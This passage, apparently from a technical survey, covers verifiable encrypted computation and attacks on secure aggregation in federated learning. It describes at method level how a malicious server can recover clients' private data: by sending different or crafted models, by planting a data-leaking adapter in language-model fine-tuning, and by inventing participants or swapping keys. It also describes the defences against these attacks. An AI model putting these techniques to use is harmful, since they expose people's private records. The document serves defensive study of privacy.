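Even the logistic regression task in the vFHE study was artificial, because encrypting the inputs took the client more work than making the prediction would have. Knabenhans and colleagues also tried Rinocchio, a proof system that works directly with the encryption's polynomials. It took the server less time than a general-purpose proof, but it can't handle rounding, so they had to reduce the task from 512 input values to 64. They also had to run the protocol three times to make a false proof sufficiently unlikely. They concluded that proofs were still far from practical for complex tasks.

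Researchers have since made progress. *Proving Correct Execution of TFHE’s Bootstrapping using plonky2* (Tremblay Thibault, 2025) describes the first practical proof of a full bootstrapping. *Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) address computations made up of additions and multiplications, called gates, in BFV and the similar scheme BGV. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) describes general-purpose proofs as largely impractical and focuses on one operation, multiplying a public matrix by an encrypted list of numbers.

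| Workload | Source | Time to prove | Proof size | Overhead over unverified encrypted computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One TFHE bootstrapping | Tremblay Thibault | Under 20 minutes | About 200 kB | Up to about 23,000 times |
| About 1 million gates in 16 layers | Zhang and colleagues | 6–12 minutes on one core | 30 MB | – |
| About 17 billion gates, compact proof | Peshawaria and colleagues | – | 52–54 MB | 21–33 times |
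| About 17 billion gates, faster proof | Peshawaria and colleagues | – | Larger | 10–14 times |
| Public matrix times encrypted list, various sizes | Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | 0.57–101.55 seconds | 183–250 kB | – |

The ratio for bootstrapping is a rough estimate. It compares the 20 minutes for the proof with the 53 milliseconds that bootstrapping took on an ordinary processor in the company Zama's first version, according to Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE Ciphertexts in Less Than One Millisecond*. The proof used a slightly modified procedure and a different computer. Bootstrapping now takes less than a millisecond on a graphics processor, which would put the ratio at around a million.

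Checking the bootstrapping proof takes less than 10 milliseconds, so the server does nearly all the computation. Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* leaves open how to extend the proof from one bootstrapping to a complete computation. A newer method in *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2026) makes the proof smaller but takes much longer to produce and check it.

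The field is improving quickly. For a task of the same size as Lasagne's, the earlier systems Phalanx and Blind Fractal needed 2.27 hours and 9.26 hours, respectively. Lasagne's time falls to 4–5 minutes if the task consists of 16 identical calculations that the server can pack together.

Laminate handles about 16,000 times as many gates. It uses an interactive proof called GKR, which reduces the server's claim about the last layer of gates to a claim about a random combination of values in the layer before, and so on until the client can check a claim about the inputs. The server therefore doesn't have to commit to all the intermediate values, which would take a lot of computation under encryption. For each request, the client does much less work than it would if it ran the whole computation itself.

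In May 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues reported an error in Laminate that would have allowed false proofs, and described an attack that exploited it. The repair made the proofs larger than earlier versions of the paper had stated, but didn't change the estimated server time. Similar corrections could change the published figures for other new systems. The Laminate figures in the table come from an October 2026 revision, which replaced estimates with measurements.

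In the matrix system, if the matrix is large enough, a client does less work encrypting its input, checking the proof and decrypting the result than it would multiplying the unencrypted numbers itself. But the matrix must be public, so a server that applies an encrypted model to encrypted data, as in HE-OFT, couldn't use this method.

Proving addition takes much less computation. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) presents a system for encryption that supports only addition and multiplication by numbers the server knows. Producing and checking a proof take about as long as the encrypted computation. This would be enough for the averages in ordinary federated learning, including those with weights that the server must keep secret.

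### The distance to a training run

As a rule of thumb, training a simple fully connected network on one example takes about six additions or multiplications per parameter, so a network with a million parameters needs about 6 million gates per example. Lasagne's test covers about a sixth of that many gates. Laminate's test covers enough gates for nearly 2,900 examples, but one pass through a dataset of 60,000 images would take about 21 times as many gates as that test, and training usually requires many passes.

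The number of sequential multiplications is a bigger obstacle than the number of gates. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so a server that trains under encryption must eventually bootstrap or ask the clients to decrypt and re-encrypt. Laminate is designed for computations of limited depth. It also works with exact arithmetic, while much encrypted machine learning uses CKKS, which is approximate.

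If Laminate's overhead did carry over to training, the small image classifier that CryptoTrain trained in 41.69 hours would take between two and a half weeks and two months. With the same overhead, HE-OFT's shortest query would take between 74 minutes and four hours instead of 443 seconds.

Having the clients repeat the computation often takes less total work than proving it. If ten clients each repeat it, they add ten times the original work, which is at the bottom of Laminate's range of proof overheads. A proof would reduce total work only with more than ten clients, perhaps more than thirty for the compact version. A single trusted auditor would add only one extra run. Proofs are more useful when the clients are phones that can't repeat the computation, or when the server's inputs are secret and nobody else can repeat it.

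### Proofs made under encryption

The large difference in overhead between bootstrapping and Laminate comes from what is proved as well as from the workload. Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang prove statements about the ciphertexts themselves, so anyone can check the proof without a key. In Laminate, the server proves the computation as if the data were unencrypted, but produces the proof under encryption. The proof can therefore leave out the noise-control steps, which don't change the hidden numbers.

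The drawback is that the proof arrives encrypted, so the client must decrypt it before checking it. A malicious server could send malformed ciphertexts in place of the proof and watch whether the client accepts them. According to Tremblay Thibault and colleagues, this approach gives no stronger privacy than encryption without a proof. The lower-overhead approach therefore protects against wrong results from a server that can't observe the client's reactions, but it doesn't protect the secret key. With threshold decryption, a group of clients would also have to decrypt the proof together.

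### Valid proofs for harmful ciphertexts

A proof about ciphertexts can also fail to protect the key. It may show that the server applied the agreed function to some ciphertexts without showing that they were the client's. A server could start with a malformed ciphertext, compute on it correctly and return a harmful result with a valid proof. Walter explains in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* that Viand and colleagues overlooked this when they claimed that encryption with a proof would withstand an attacker who could use a decryption oracle before trying to break a ciphertext. Manulis and Nguyen disproved the claim in 2024.

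Walter's remedy is for the client to keep a copy of the ciphertexts it sent and the function it requested, and to accept only a proof about exactly those. He defines the resulting guarantee, semi-active security, with a game much like Li and Micciancio's. The attacker may submit any ciphertext for decryption, but it must state which function and which earlier ciphertexts produced it, and the client checks this claim before decrypting. This guarantee is stronger than IND-CPA, so a computationally demanding proof does improve privacy.

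However, Walter's definition covers a single client that encrypts everything itself with a secret key. In joint training, a dishonest client could supply a malformed ciphertext, so every client would have to prove that it had encrypted its data properly. Manulis and Nguyen built schemes with such checks and a stronger guarantee, but in the most compact versions the server must also prove that it checked the clients' proofs, which probably adds considerable overhead. For encryption that supports only addition, Checri, Clet and colleagues (2025) took a first step toward similar protection with simpler tools, though they say that a practical version needs more work.

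Even a proof about the right inputs can't make every decrypted result safe to share. Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS uses correctly computed answers, so a valid proof would not prevent it, and Walter leaves approximate schemes to future work. Clients that share CKKS results therefore still need noise flooding, but a proof would rule out the oversized errors that make flooding unreliable against a malicious server. Exact schemes likewise still need settings that keep failed decryptions rare, and a proof would rule out the oversized errors that make those settings unreliable.

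### Decrypting only after a check

Some services need the server to learn a result. For example, a mail provider that filters encrypted messages has to know which ones are spam. Asking the client to decrypt each answer would be slow, and giving the server the key would let it read the messages. Conditional decryption lets the server decrypt the result of one agreed function and nothing else. An earlier design by Goldwasser and colleagues does this by hiding the client's secret key in a garbled circuit, an encrypted program that the server can run without seeing its inner workings.

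Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues showed in *IND-CPAC* (2025) that this arrangement is unsafe with a malicious server. The server can make small changes to a ciphertext and see how the decrypted result changes, which gives it a decryption oracle it can use without the client's involvement. They used this to recover the errors in the ciphertexts and then the whole key. Their attack works in principle against all the practical exact schemes.

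In the repaired design, the server must prove that it computed the agreed function honestly. The garbled circuit checks the proof and decrypts the result only if the proof is valid. Because both steps happen inside the circuit, the server can't skip the check or tamper with anything between the two. The server has to do the extra computation for both the proof and the check. Checking the proof inside the garbled circuit takes much more work than checking it openly.

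In training, a server could use conditional decryption to learn only whether a model has stopped improving, and so when to stop training. The client's reactions would no longer matter, but the server would still learn the permitted answer each time. The system's designers would have to work out how much a long series of those answers could reveal about the training data.

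## Can a server learn a client's data by choosing the model it sends?

A server can do this if the clients train on whatever model it sends. Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the server chooses the model the updates are computed from, and it can pick one that makes their sum reveal a single client's data. Clients can stop the server from singling anyone out by checking that they all received the same model. This check adds very little overhead, but it doesn't stop a server that sends the same harmful model to everyone.

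### An input that the server can influence

Security proofs for secure aggregation take the honest clients' updates as given, even when they allow for a malicious server. In training, however, a client's update $x_i$ depends on the model:

$$x_i = U(w_i, D_i)$$

Here $D_i$ is the client's data, $w_i$ is the model it received and $U$ is the training procedure. An honest client follows $U$, but the server chooses $w_i$, and ordinary secure aggregation doesn't force the server to send every client the same model.

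*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this gap. Suppose the server tries to learn C's private number, 7. It sends C the real model, and it sends A and B a "silent" model that produces an update of zero whatever data they hold. The clients then use the same masks as in the first example, again modulo 100.

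| Client | Model received | Update | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | 0 | 0 + 57 + 81 = 138 | 38 |
| B | Silent | 0 | 0 − 57 + 24 = −33 | 67 |
| C | Real | 7 | 7 − 81 − 24 = −98 | 2 |

The three messages add up to 107, so the total is 7. The masks worked as they should, and the server learned only the total, but that total equals C's number.

A better aggregation protocol would not help, because even the trusted party imagined in the security proofs would have announced 7. Pasquini and colleagues make this point by replacing the protocol with that trusted party in their analysis. Adding clients doesn't help either. A larger group normally hides each member better, but the silent clients' contributions sum to zero however many there are. The server needs no accomplices among the clients and no prior knowledge of their data.

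### Silencing the other clients

A silent model is possible because many networks use neurons that pass a result on only if it is positive. If a layer's neurons never pass anything on, a small change in their parameters doesn't affect the model's output, so the gradient is zero. This sometimes happens by accident in ordinary training. In federated learning with several local training steps, the silent clients' models don't change, so the server can subtract them from the total.

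The server then holds the target's update as if there had been no secure aggregation. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed sample images from two datasets by applying an existing inversion method to such an update. Valadi and colleagues found that many modern image networks resist inversion, but this gives limited reassurance here because they left out servers that tamper with the model. A malicious server can also send the target a model that leaks more than usual.

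The attack exposes one client per round, and the server can run honest rounds in between. The silenced clients can easily detect it, because an all-zero gradient almost never occurs in honest training. If they refuse to continue, too few clients remain for the server to remove the masks. The target sees nothing unusual, so it can't protect itself without information from the others.

### Testing for one record

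A second attack by Pasquini and colleagues is harder to spot because it suppresses the gradients of only a few parameters. The server trains the target's model so that those parameters receive a nonzero gradient only if the batch contains a particular item, such as a certain photograph. In the models sent to everyone else, the same parameters always receive a gradient of zero. That part of the sum therefore comes from the target alone, and the server can tell from it whether the target's batch contained that item.

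The experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and three collections of small photographs. The attacker practiced on one collection and the clients trained on another, in six pairings. The attack needed only two parameters, about 0.0007% of the network, to reveal whether a given photograph was in the batch. It never missed a photograph that was there, but similar-looking pictures sometimes caused false positives. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 photographs and above 96% in the worst case. Ordinary updates contain many zeros late in training, so two more don't stand out.

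Even a yes-or-no answer can leak sensitive information. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a person's scan is in the data reveals that person's diagnosis.

In *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the server attacks all clients at once to learn their labels, the categories the model is supposed to predict. It sends each client a model that differs from the original in a single layer, so that each client's response differs in a way the server knows. The server then treats the sum of the responses as a system of equations and solves for each client's labels. In the variant of training where clients send a single gradient, the attack recovered every client's labels with 100% accuracy across several datasets and networks.

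### Recovering whole batches

Other attacks recover the training examples themselves. Many build on the division trick described earlier, which needs a neuron that only one example activated. A malicious server can choose parameters that spread the examples over different neurons. Earlier attacks of this kind often needed an extra layer at the front of the network, which clients could easily notice.

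Three recent attacks avoid that extra layer in different settings. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the network's structure unchanged and uses a layer it already has. *MAUI* (Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies federated transfer learning, in which the server supplies a pretrained network and the clients train only its last few layers. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides the attack in an adapter added to a frozen language model.

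| | Gong and colleagues | Dabholkar and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server controls | All parameters, but not the structure | The pretrained network and the last layers | One adapter, including its structure |
| Data | Images, text and audio | Images | News, reading questions, medical records, math problems |
| Models | Small four-layer networks | Six image classifiers with up to 87 million parameters | Four language models with up to 3 billion parameters |
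| Clients | 10 in the secure aggregation test | 1 | 10, with 800 examples each |
| Batch size | 32–256 | 8–512 in the recovery tests | 50 |
| Secure aggregation | In one test | No | Yes |
| Share of examples recovered | Over 80% of a batch of 384, by calculation | About 80% of a batch of 8, and 26–37% of a batch of 512 | 53–80% of the target's data |

Researchers often measure the quality of copied images in decibels. An average error of 10% of the brightness range corresponds to 20 decibels, and every further 20 decibels means an error ten times smaller. Gong and colleagues report 92–121 decibels for batches of 32 images and 33–42 for batches of 256. Even at 33 decibels, a copy would look nearly perfect. Their secure aggregation test used total batches of 320 and 640 images from ten clients and reached 53.7 and 51.9 decibels. The server again had to send each client a different model to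 keep their contributions apart.

Dabholkar and colleagues' copies are rougher, at 17–25 decibels. Their server receives much less, because the clients send gradients only for the last layers. It first recovers each image's features and then searches for an image that would produce them. The share in the table refers to recovered features. Larger batches lower that share but don't make the individual copies worse.

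For text, the quality of the recovered data depends on how the clients train. With plain gradient descent, Shi and colleagues recovered passages almost word for word. With AdamW, the more common method for language models, many words came out wrong, but names and the general meaning often survived. In tests with GPT-2, the adapter never lowered accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points. The attacker also needs public text that resembles the clients' data. When the public text and the clients' data came from different collections, the share recovered varied between 25% and 74%.

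### Making sure that everyone has the same model

Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways to stop a server from sending different models to different clients. In the first, each client signs a fingerprint of the model it received, and the server passes the signed fingerprints to the other clients. The server can't alter them without invalidating the signatures, so any client that sees a mismatch can stop. A fingerprint is typically 32 bytes and a signature 64, so a client in a group of 1,000 would download about 96 kB. The bigger drawback is an extra round of messages, during which phones may drop out, although clients can sometimes combine this round with the setup of the masks.

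The second way needs no extra round. Each client derives its mask with another client from their shared secret and the model it received. If two clients received the same model, their masks match and cancel as usual. Suppose A and B again receive the silent model and C the real one. A and B still both calculate 57 for their mask. But A and C now calculate 81 and 16 for theirs, and B and C calculate 24 and 40.

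- A sends 38, as before.
- B sends 67, as before.
- C sends 7 − 16 − 40 = −49, which becomes 51.

The total is 156, or 56 modulo 100. This is C's 7 plus a leftover of 49 that the server can't calculate, so the total reveals nothing about C. The extra computation is small because each client only includes the model in a calculation it already performs.

Both methods require clients to know each other's public keys in advance, as the malicious-server version of Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol already does. Clients can also detect from the signatures that something is wrong, whereas mismatched masks only spoil the total. A malicious server can ruin a round with either method, but it could do that anyway by not responding. Neither method suits asynchronous training, where clients deliberately work on different versions of the model.

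Not all protocols include such a check. Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *RLSA-PFL*, compare several and find that Flamingo detects inconsistent models, but Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol and its faster successor, SecAgg+, do not. In their own design, clients send authentication codes for the model through a few intermediate servers. This adds traffic and works if at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends checking that clients have the same model.

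Clients can still check a model they aren't allowed to see. In *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), the server keeps its model secret by splitting it among small committees of clients, who verify that they all received the same model before they compute anything. Together, the protections against malicious parties, including this check, raise a client's computing time for one training step on handwritten digits from under 350 to under 700 milliseconds.

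### When everyone receives the same harmful model

A consistency check stops the silencing attack, because sending a silencing model to every client makes the total zero. It also stops the attack by Wang and colleagues, which uses differences between the models to tell clients apart. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that the server can still send the same harmful model to all clients.

With the yes-or-no attack, the server then learns that somebody in the group has the photograph, but not who. In a group of ten hospitals that all treat the same disease, this would still reveal the patient's diagnosis.

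Attacks that recover whole batches can lose even less to secure aggregation. If ten clients each compute a single gradient on 32 images with the same model, the sum of their gradients is the same as for one client with a batch of 320. That batch is only slightly larger than the 256 images that Gong and colleagues recovered well from one client, so their attack would probably still work on a small group, although the server wouldn't know which client each image came from.

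Shi and colleagues describe the same limit for their attack. If the server sends every client the same adapter, it gets examples from all the clients' combined data. It needs to send different adapters only to single out a victim. Hiding which client an example came from may not protect much if the text itself contains a patient's name and hospital. A server that has filled the round with invented participants would know the source anyway.

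Large groups are better protected because the adapter's size grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples it can recover. An adapter that can recover 2,000 examples takes up about 200 MB. Covering the 8,000 examples of the ten clients in the experiment would take about 800 MB, and covering a million such clients would take about 80 TB, which no phone could download. The server could still try to recover a small part of the data and repeat the attack in later rounds. With a consistency check, a phone user therefore faces a small chance of being among those exposed instead of a targeted attack.

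### Inspecting the model

Clients can also examine the model before they send an update. Dabholkar and colleagues tested a simple check that scores how varied a layer's weights are from 0 to 1. Layers trained in the usual way scored above 0.99, while the handcrafted layers in earlier attacks scored below 0.5. Gong and colleagues' attack uses similar regular patterns, so this check would probably catch it even though the attack doesn't change the network's structure.

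Dabholkar and colleagues' own attack passes the check because its harmful weights are produced by training and so look like those of any other trained network.

Other researchers are more optimistic about inspection. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical test of the parameters that flags the attacks known at the time, including those that use trained weights, but all three attacks in the table appeared later. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Carletti, Foggia and colleagues look for improbable weight patterns and for unusual behavior of the error and gradients during training. They report that clients can detect newer attacks designed to be stealthy.

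Inspection takes little computing and requires no change to the protocol, but the attacker can find out what the clients look for. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, in which the server tampers with the finished model. A test for unusually large changes caught crude tampering but was of limited use against a server that kept its changes within the normal range. Changing an attack to pass inspection may still make it less effective, as Shi and colleagues expect for their adapter, which contains repeated values that a client could look for.

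Inspection also requires access to the parameters, which clients don't have in NOMAI or in systems that keep the model encrypted.

### Leaving the server less to choose

Clients that fine-tune a well-known public model can download it from its publisher instead of the server, or compare the fingerprint of the server's copy with the published one. The server then can't tamper with the part that stays frozen during fine-tuning, often called the backbone. But because the backbone is frozen, the clients can't adapt it to their data, which may lower accuracy.

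This would weaken the attack by Dabholkar and colleagues, in which the server trains the backbone so that different images produce clearly different features. In an ordinary backbone, very different images can have almost identical features, so the server can't tell which one the client used. An earlier attack on ordinary backbones reached only 9–12 decibels on ImageNet photographs, compared with 17–25 for theirs. But the server could still recover the features by manipulating the last layers, and features can be sensitive too. A public backbone would also give the server the distinct features it needs if the publisher had trained it the same way.

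A fixed backbone doesn't stop the attack by Shi and colleagues, because the harmful part is the adapter. Clients could avoid the attack by creating the adapter themselves from an agreed design and a public random number. They would lose nothing, because a new adapter hasn't learned anything yet. The attack also needs a component that ordinary adapters lack, and it works poorly if that component must take the compact form of LoRA, a popular type of adapter.

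These precautions cover only the start of training, since the server normally sends out new parameters after every round. Clients can instead verify the total, as described earlier, and apply it to the old model themselves. The server then can't choose the next model freely, although it could still influence the total through clients it controls. The extra work is verifying the total. This approach suits hospitals that take part in every round, but not phones that join for a single round, because they don't have the previous model.

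### Adding noise

Differential privacy can protect clients even if they don't recognize a harmful model. Each client limits the size of its update and adds random noise before sending it. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number $\varepsilon$. Roughly speaking, seeing the noisy update can change an attacker's odds that a particular record is in the data by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. That factor is about 2.7 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\varepsilon = 10$, so a large $\varepsilon$ guarantees very little.

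At $\varepsilon = 10$, Gong and colleagues still recovered images at about 20 decibels, and stronger noise made training much less accurate. Dabholkar and colleagues recovered nothing useful at $\varepsilon = 10$, but they considered the loss of accuracy at that setting unacceptable. At $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, their attack still recovered 25–50% of the images in batches of eight. The results aren't directly comparable because the two groups used different kinds of noise.

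In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise to the total, so a malicious server can leave it out. Pasquini and colleagues noted in 2021 that leading federated learning software used this form of differential privacy.

Clients can combine noise with secure aggregation, so that each adds a little noise and only the total has enough to protect an update. If the server silences every client except C, the others still add their noise, which protects C's update. The formal guarantee covers this case because it allows for an attacker who knows all the other updates. But anything the server learns from the noisy total must be about C. Clients that collude with the server can leave out their noise, and if 30 out of 100 do so, the variance of the total noise falls by 30%.

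Noise distorts the averaged update less in large groups. If every client adds the full amount to its own update, averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of clients, which is 100 for 10,000 phones but only about 3 for ten hospitals. A consistency check also protects the hospitals less, because their combined batches may be small enough for an attacker to recover.

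## Can a server isolate a client by misreporting who takes part?

Secure aggregation hides a client's update only among the updates of other honest clients. In most designs the server chooses the participants, relays their keys and reports which of them have dropped out, so a malicious server can arrange a round in which a client has no other honest clients to hide among. Registered keys, signed dropout lists and random selection can prevent this. They add little communication or computation, but clients must rely on something other than the server, such as a trustworthy list of keys.

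### One real client among invented ones

In the masking example, A, B and C hold 12, 30 and 7, and the total is 49. Each number lies between 0 and 33. If the server controls some of the participants, it can read their numbers and subtract them from the total.

| Participants the server invented | What remains of the total | Possible values for A's number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0 to 33 |
| C | 42 | 9 to 33 |
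| B and C | 12 | 12 |

In the last case the server doesn't need the total. The server itself agreed on the masks 57 and 81 with A, so it can subtract them from A's message of 50 and get −88, which is 12 modulo 100. A notices nothing, because the invented clients send correct messages.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, point out that a server can isolate a client with fake devices using only its normal powers. Its job already includes adding devices to the pool and choosing who takes part in each round. To isolate one client in a round of 100, it needs only 99 fake devices, even if the pool contains a million real phones.

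Google researchers once added 189 devices under their own control to the training of the company's phone keyboard, alongside real users' devices. They did this for research, but it shows that an operator can add its own participants to a live system. Boenisch and colleagues also consider a few employees acting on their own, since two or three people can often approve a change to a company's software. A server altered this way could behave honestly in almost every round and so still produce a good model.

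A server that chooses the participants may be able to isolate a client without fake devices. It can leave that client out of a round late in training and compare successive totals, as described earlier.

### Why distributed noise doesn't repair this

When each client adds only a small share of the noise, the protection again depends on the other participants. If the server controls 99 of 100 clients and they add nothing, only 1% of the intended variance remains, and the noise is typically a tenth of its intended size. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ then grows roughly tenfold, so an intended value of 1 becomes about 10, which is a very weak guarantee.

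Boenisch and colleagues combined this with a specially crafted model and reconstructed images and text from the isolated client's update in several noise settings. They also found that the noise protected some training examples less than others. Before adding noise, a client shrinks its update only if the whole update exceeds a size limit. But an attacker extracts an example from the part of the update that belongs to a single neuron. If that part is large but the rest is small enough to keep the whole update under the limit, the client doesn't shrink it, and the example stands out from the noise.

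A client that adds the full amount of noise itself doesn't depend on anyone else, but the model becomes less accurate. The participants could also generate the noise jointly in a cryptographic protocol. Boenisch and colleagues consider this promising in principle, but think it requires too much communication for large updates. They conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves. This advice is sound where the server fully controls who participates, but some protocols limit that control.

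### Swapped keys and contradictory dropout reports

A server can also isolate a client whose fellow participants are all real. Clients set up their masks by exchanging public keys through the server. If the server sends clients A and B its own public key in place of each other's, it shares a secret with each of them, while they believe they share one with each other. Once it has done this with all of A's partners, it knows every mask that A uses.

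A server can exploit the procedure for removing leftover masks by falsely reporting dropouts. Each client also adds a second mask that it shares with nobody. If A's second mask is 36, A sends 12 + 57 + 81 + 36 = 186, or 86 modulo 100.

- If A stays in the round, the others help the server remove the 36. This leaves 50, which the masks 57 and 81 still protect.
- If A drops out, they help the server remove the 57 and the 81. This leaves 48, which the 36 still protects.

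A server that obtains both kinds of help can calculate 12. Each of the other clients holds a share of both secrets and reveals only one, depending on whether it believes A is still there. As Ma, Woods and colleagues explain in *Flamingo* (2023), a malicious server can therefore tell different clients different things. If ten clients hold shares and any five can rebuild a secret, the server tells five that A has dropped out and the other five that A is present.

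### The version of Bonawitz's protocol for a malicious server

Bonawitz and colleagues published two versions of their protocol. The simpler version assumes a semi-honest server, and the stronger version keeps updates private from a malicious server. In the stronger version, every client has a long-term signing key, and all clients can look up the matching public keys in a registry that the server does not control. A round has five steps.

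1. **Keys.** Each client creates new keys for the round and signs them. The server passes them on, and the recipients check the signatures against the registry. A server that swapped a key would have to forge a signature.
2. **Shares.** Each client splits the secrets behind its masks into shares, encrypts each share for its recipient and sends them through the server. It continues only if enough clients have supplied valid keys.
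3. **Masked updates.** Each client sends its masked update.
4. **Consistency.** The server announces which updates have arrived. Each client signs the list it received, and the server passes the signatures on to the others.
5. **Unmasking.** A client checks that at least $t$ clients have signed the same list as it did. Only then does it reveal one share for each client, of the private mask for those on the list and of the pairwise secret for those missing.

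The semi-honest version leaves out the signatures and the fourth step, so it takes four round trips between clients and server instead of five.

The signatures work only if the threshold $t$ is high enough. To get help with two contradictory lists, the server needs $t$ signatures on each. An honest client signs only one list, but a client that colludes with the server can sign both. With $n$ clients, of which $c$ collude, the server can therefore collect at most $n + c$ signatures. The attack is impossible if

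$$2t > n + c$$

With ten clients and a threshold of seven, the server would need 14 signatures and therefore at least four colluders. With 100 clients and a threshold of 67, the protocol withstands up to 33 colluders. The total then covers at least 67 clients, at least 34 of them honest.

The higher threshold makes a round less tolerant of dropouts, which timings don't reflect. With a semi-honest server, the threshold only has to exceed the number of colluders, so 34 would be enough to withstand 33 of them, and a round could survive the loss of 66 clients. With a malicious server, the same round fails if more than 33 clients drop out. This matters for phones, though it may matter little to hospitals with reliable connections.

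In a round with 1,000 clients, each client downloads about 64 kB of signatures with the keys and another 64 kB with the lists. A masked update with a million parameters takes about 4 MB, so the signatures add around 3% to the traffic. The extra round trip is probably more noticeable, because the server has to wait for slow clients once more, and some may disconnect while it waits.

### Is a trusted third party unavoidable?

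Gilbert (2022) argues in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* that existing secure aggregation is inadequate against a fully malicious server. Gilbert rejects a separate key registry as a solution because an attacker with money could bribe, compromise or impersonate whoever runs it. Without such a registry, the server can invent as many clients as it likes and place itself between the real ones.

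The argument is right for clients that have no source of information except the server. Such a client can't distinguish a round with 99 real participants from one in which the server runs 99 copies of the ordinary client software, because the messages it sends and receives look the same in both cases. Better cryptography can't change this, since the server can follow any protocol correctly on behalf of its invented clients.

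But the stronger version of the secure aggregation protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues withstands a malicious server if clients can obtain one another's genuine keys. Gilbert says the protocol requires a semi-honest server, which is true only of the simpler version.

The outside help can be quite limited. A registry never receives an update, and its operator could do harm only by working with the server. It can keep its entries in a public log, so people can notice if someone replaces their key. Ten hospitals may not need a third party at all, because their staff can compare key fingerprints over the phone, but they still need some contact that doesn't pass through the server.

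Gilbert's objection has more force for a service with millions of users. A registered key proves that a message comes from a certain account, but not that the account belongs to a real person. If the server's operator can open accounts freely, it can register invented clients, and their signatures will be valid. The guarantee then fails once a round includes more of these clients than the permitted number.

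Gilbert proposes that clients rely on noise instead of secure aggregation, and add more noise when more clients take part. Gilbert found that clients in large enough groups can add enough noise to defeat the known reconstruction attacks without significantly harming the model. This works even for an isolated client, since the noise protects each update separately. It is less suitable for small groups such as ten hospitals, and resistance to known attacks is a weaker assurance than a proof. Each client also has to know how many others are taking part, and a server could understate that number to make the client add less noise.

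### Choosing participants at random

A server with a few fake accounts in a large pool is dangerous mainly because it can put them all in the same round. In Flamingo, the server doesn't choose which clients take part. Before training starts, all parties receive the same random seed from a source they trust, such as a public service that regularly publishes random numbers. Everyone can use this seed to calculate which clients take part in each round and which pairs share masks.

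Suppose the pool has 100,000 clients, 1,000 of which belong to the server, and each round has 50 participants. A server that chooses the participants freely can surround a victim with 49 of its own clients in any round. If selection is random, one of the server's clients takes part every two rounds on average, and the chance that all 49 of a victim's fellow participants belong to the server is about one in $10^{98}$.

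However, random selection only limits the server's share of participants to roughly its share of registered clients. If half of the registered clients are fake, about half of the participants in each round will be too. Ma and colleagues assume that the list of clients is fixed before training and that the attacker chooses which ones to corrupt independently of the seed. If the server could register new clients after seeing the seed, it might be able to place them in a victim's rounds.

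The seed also selects the decryptors, the clients that help remove the masks (60 in the main tests). They take over the consistency check from the other clients, so most clients send a single message and can then disconnect. Each decryptor signs the server's list of present and missing clients, and continues only if at least two thirds of the decryptors have signed the same list. It also checks that enough clients are present and that each of them shares masks with enough others.

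That last check makes it very likely that at least one of those other clients is honest. If 10% of clients collude with the server, the chance that 13 randomly chosen partners all collude is one in ten trillion.

Flamingo requires that twice the share of decryptors who drop out, plus the share who collude, stays below one third. With 60 decryptors, five could drop out and nine could collude. Its guarantee is stronger than that of SecAgg+, the successor to Bonawitz's protocol. In a round of 5,000 clients where 20% drop out and another 20% collude, a malicious server running SecAgg+ could learn separate totals for two groups of clients. With Flamingo, it learns one total that covers at least 3,000 clients.

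Flamingo also lets clients reuse their long-term secrets, which avoids a new setup in every round but gives the server another chance to misreport dropouts. The server could ask for one of a client's masks in the current round and for the other in a later round, when the decryptors no longer have a record of the first request. To prevent this, clients attach the round number to the encrypted secrets behind their masks, and the decryptors sign the round number together with the list.

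### What Flamingo costs

SecAgg+ needs six round trips for one sum when it has to withstand a malicious server. Flamingo needs three, and only the first involves all participants. In a simulation with realistic network delays, Flamingo computed ten sums three times as fast as SecAgg+, even counting Flamingo's one-time setup. It trained a network to recognize handwritten characters in about 40 minutes, compared with roughly 3.5 hours for SecAgg+.

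Flamingo is faster than SecAgg+ because it spends less time waiting for slow clients to reply, although its computation takes longer. For one sum over 1,000 clients with 16,000 parameters each, Flamingo's server needed about 2.5 seconds of computing and SecAgg+'s needed 1.4. An ordinary client needed 0.22 seconds in Flamingo and less than 0.1 in SecAgg+, and a decryptor in Flamingo needed another 0.66.

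Ma and colleagues gave SecAgg+ an advantage in the comparison by removing a restriction that would have slowed it further, though this may have weakened its security. But both protocols are designed for a malicious server, so the result doesn't measure how much overhead that protection adds for a client. Flamingo protects only the privacy of the updates, so a malicious server can still announce a false total.

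### Malicious clients and a semi-honest server

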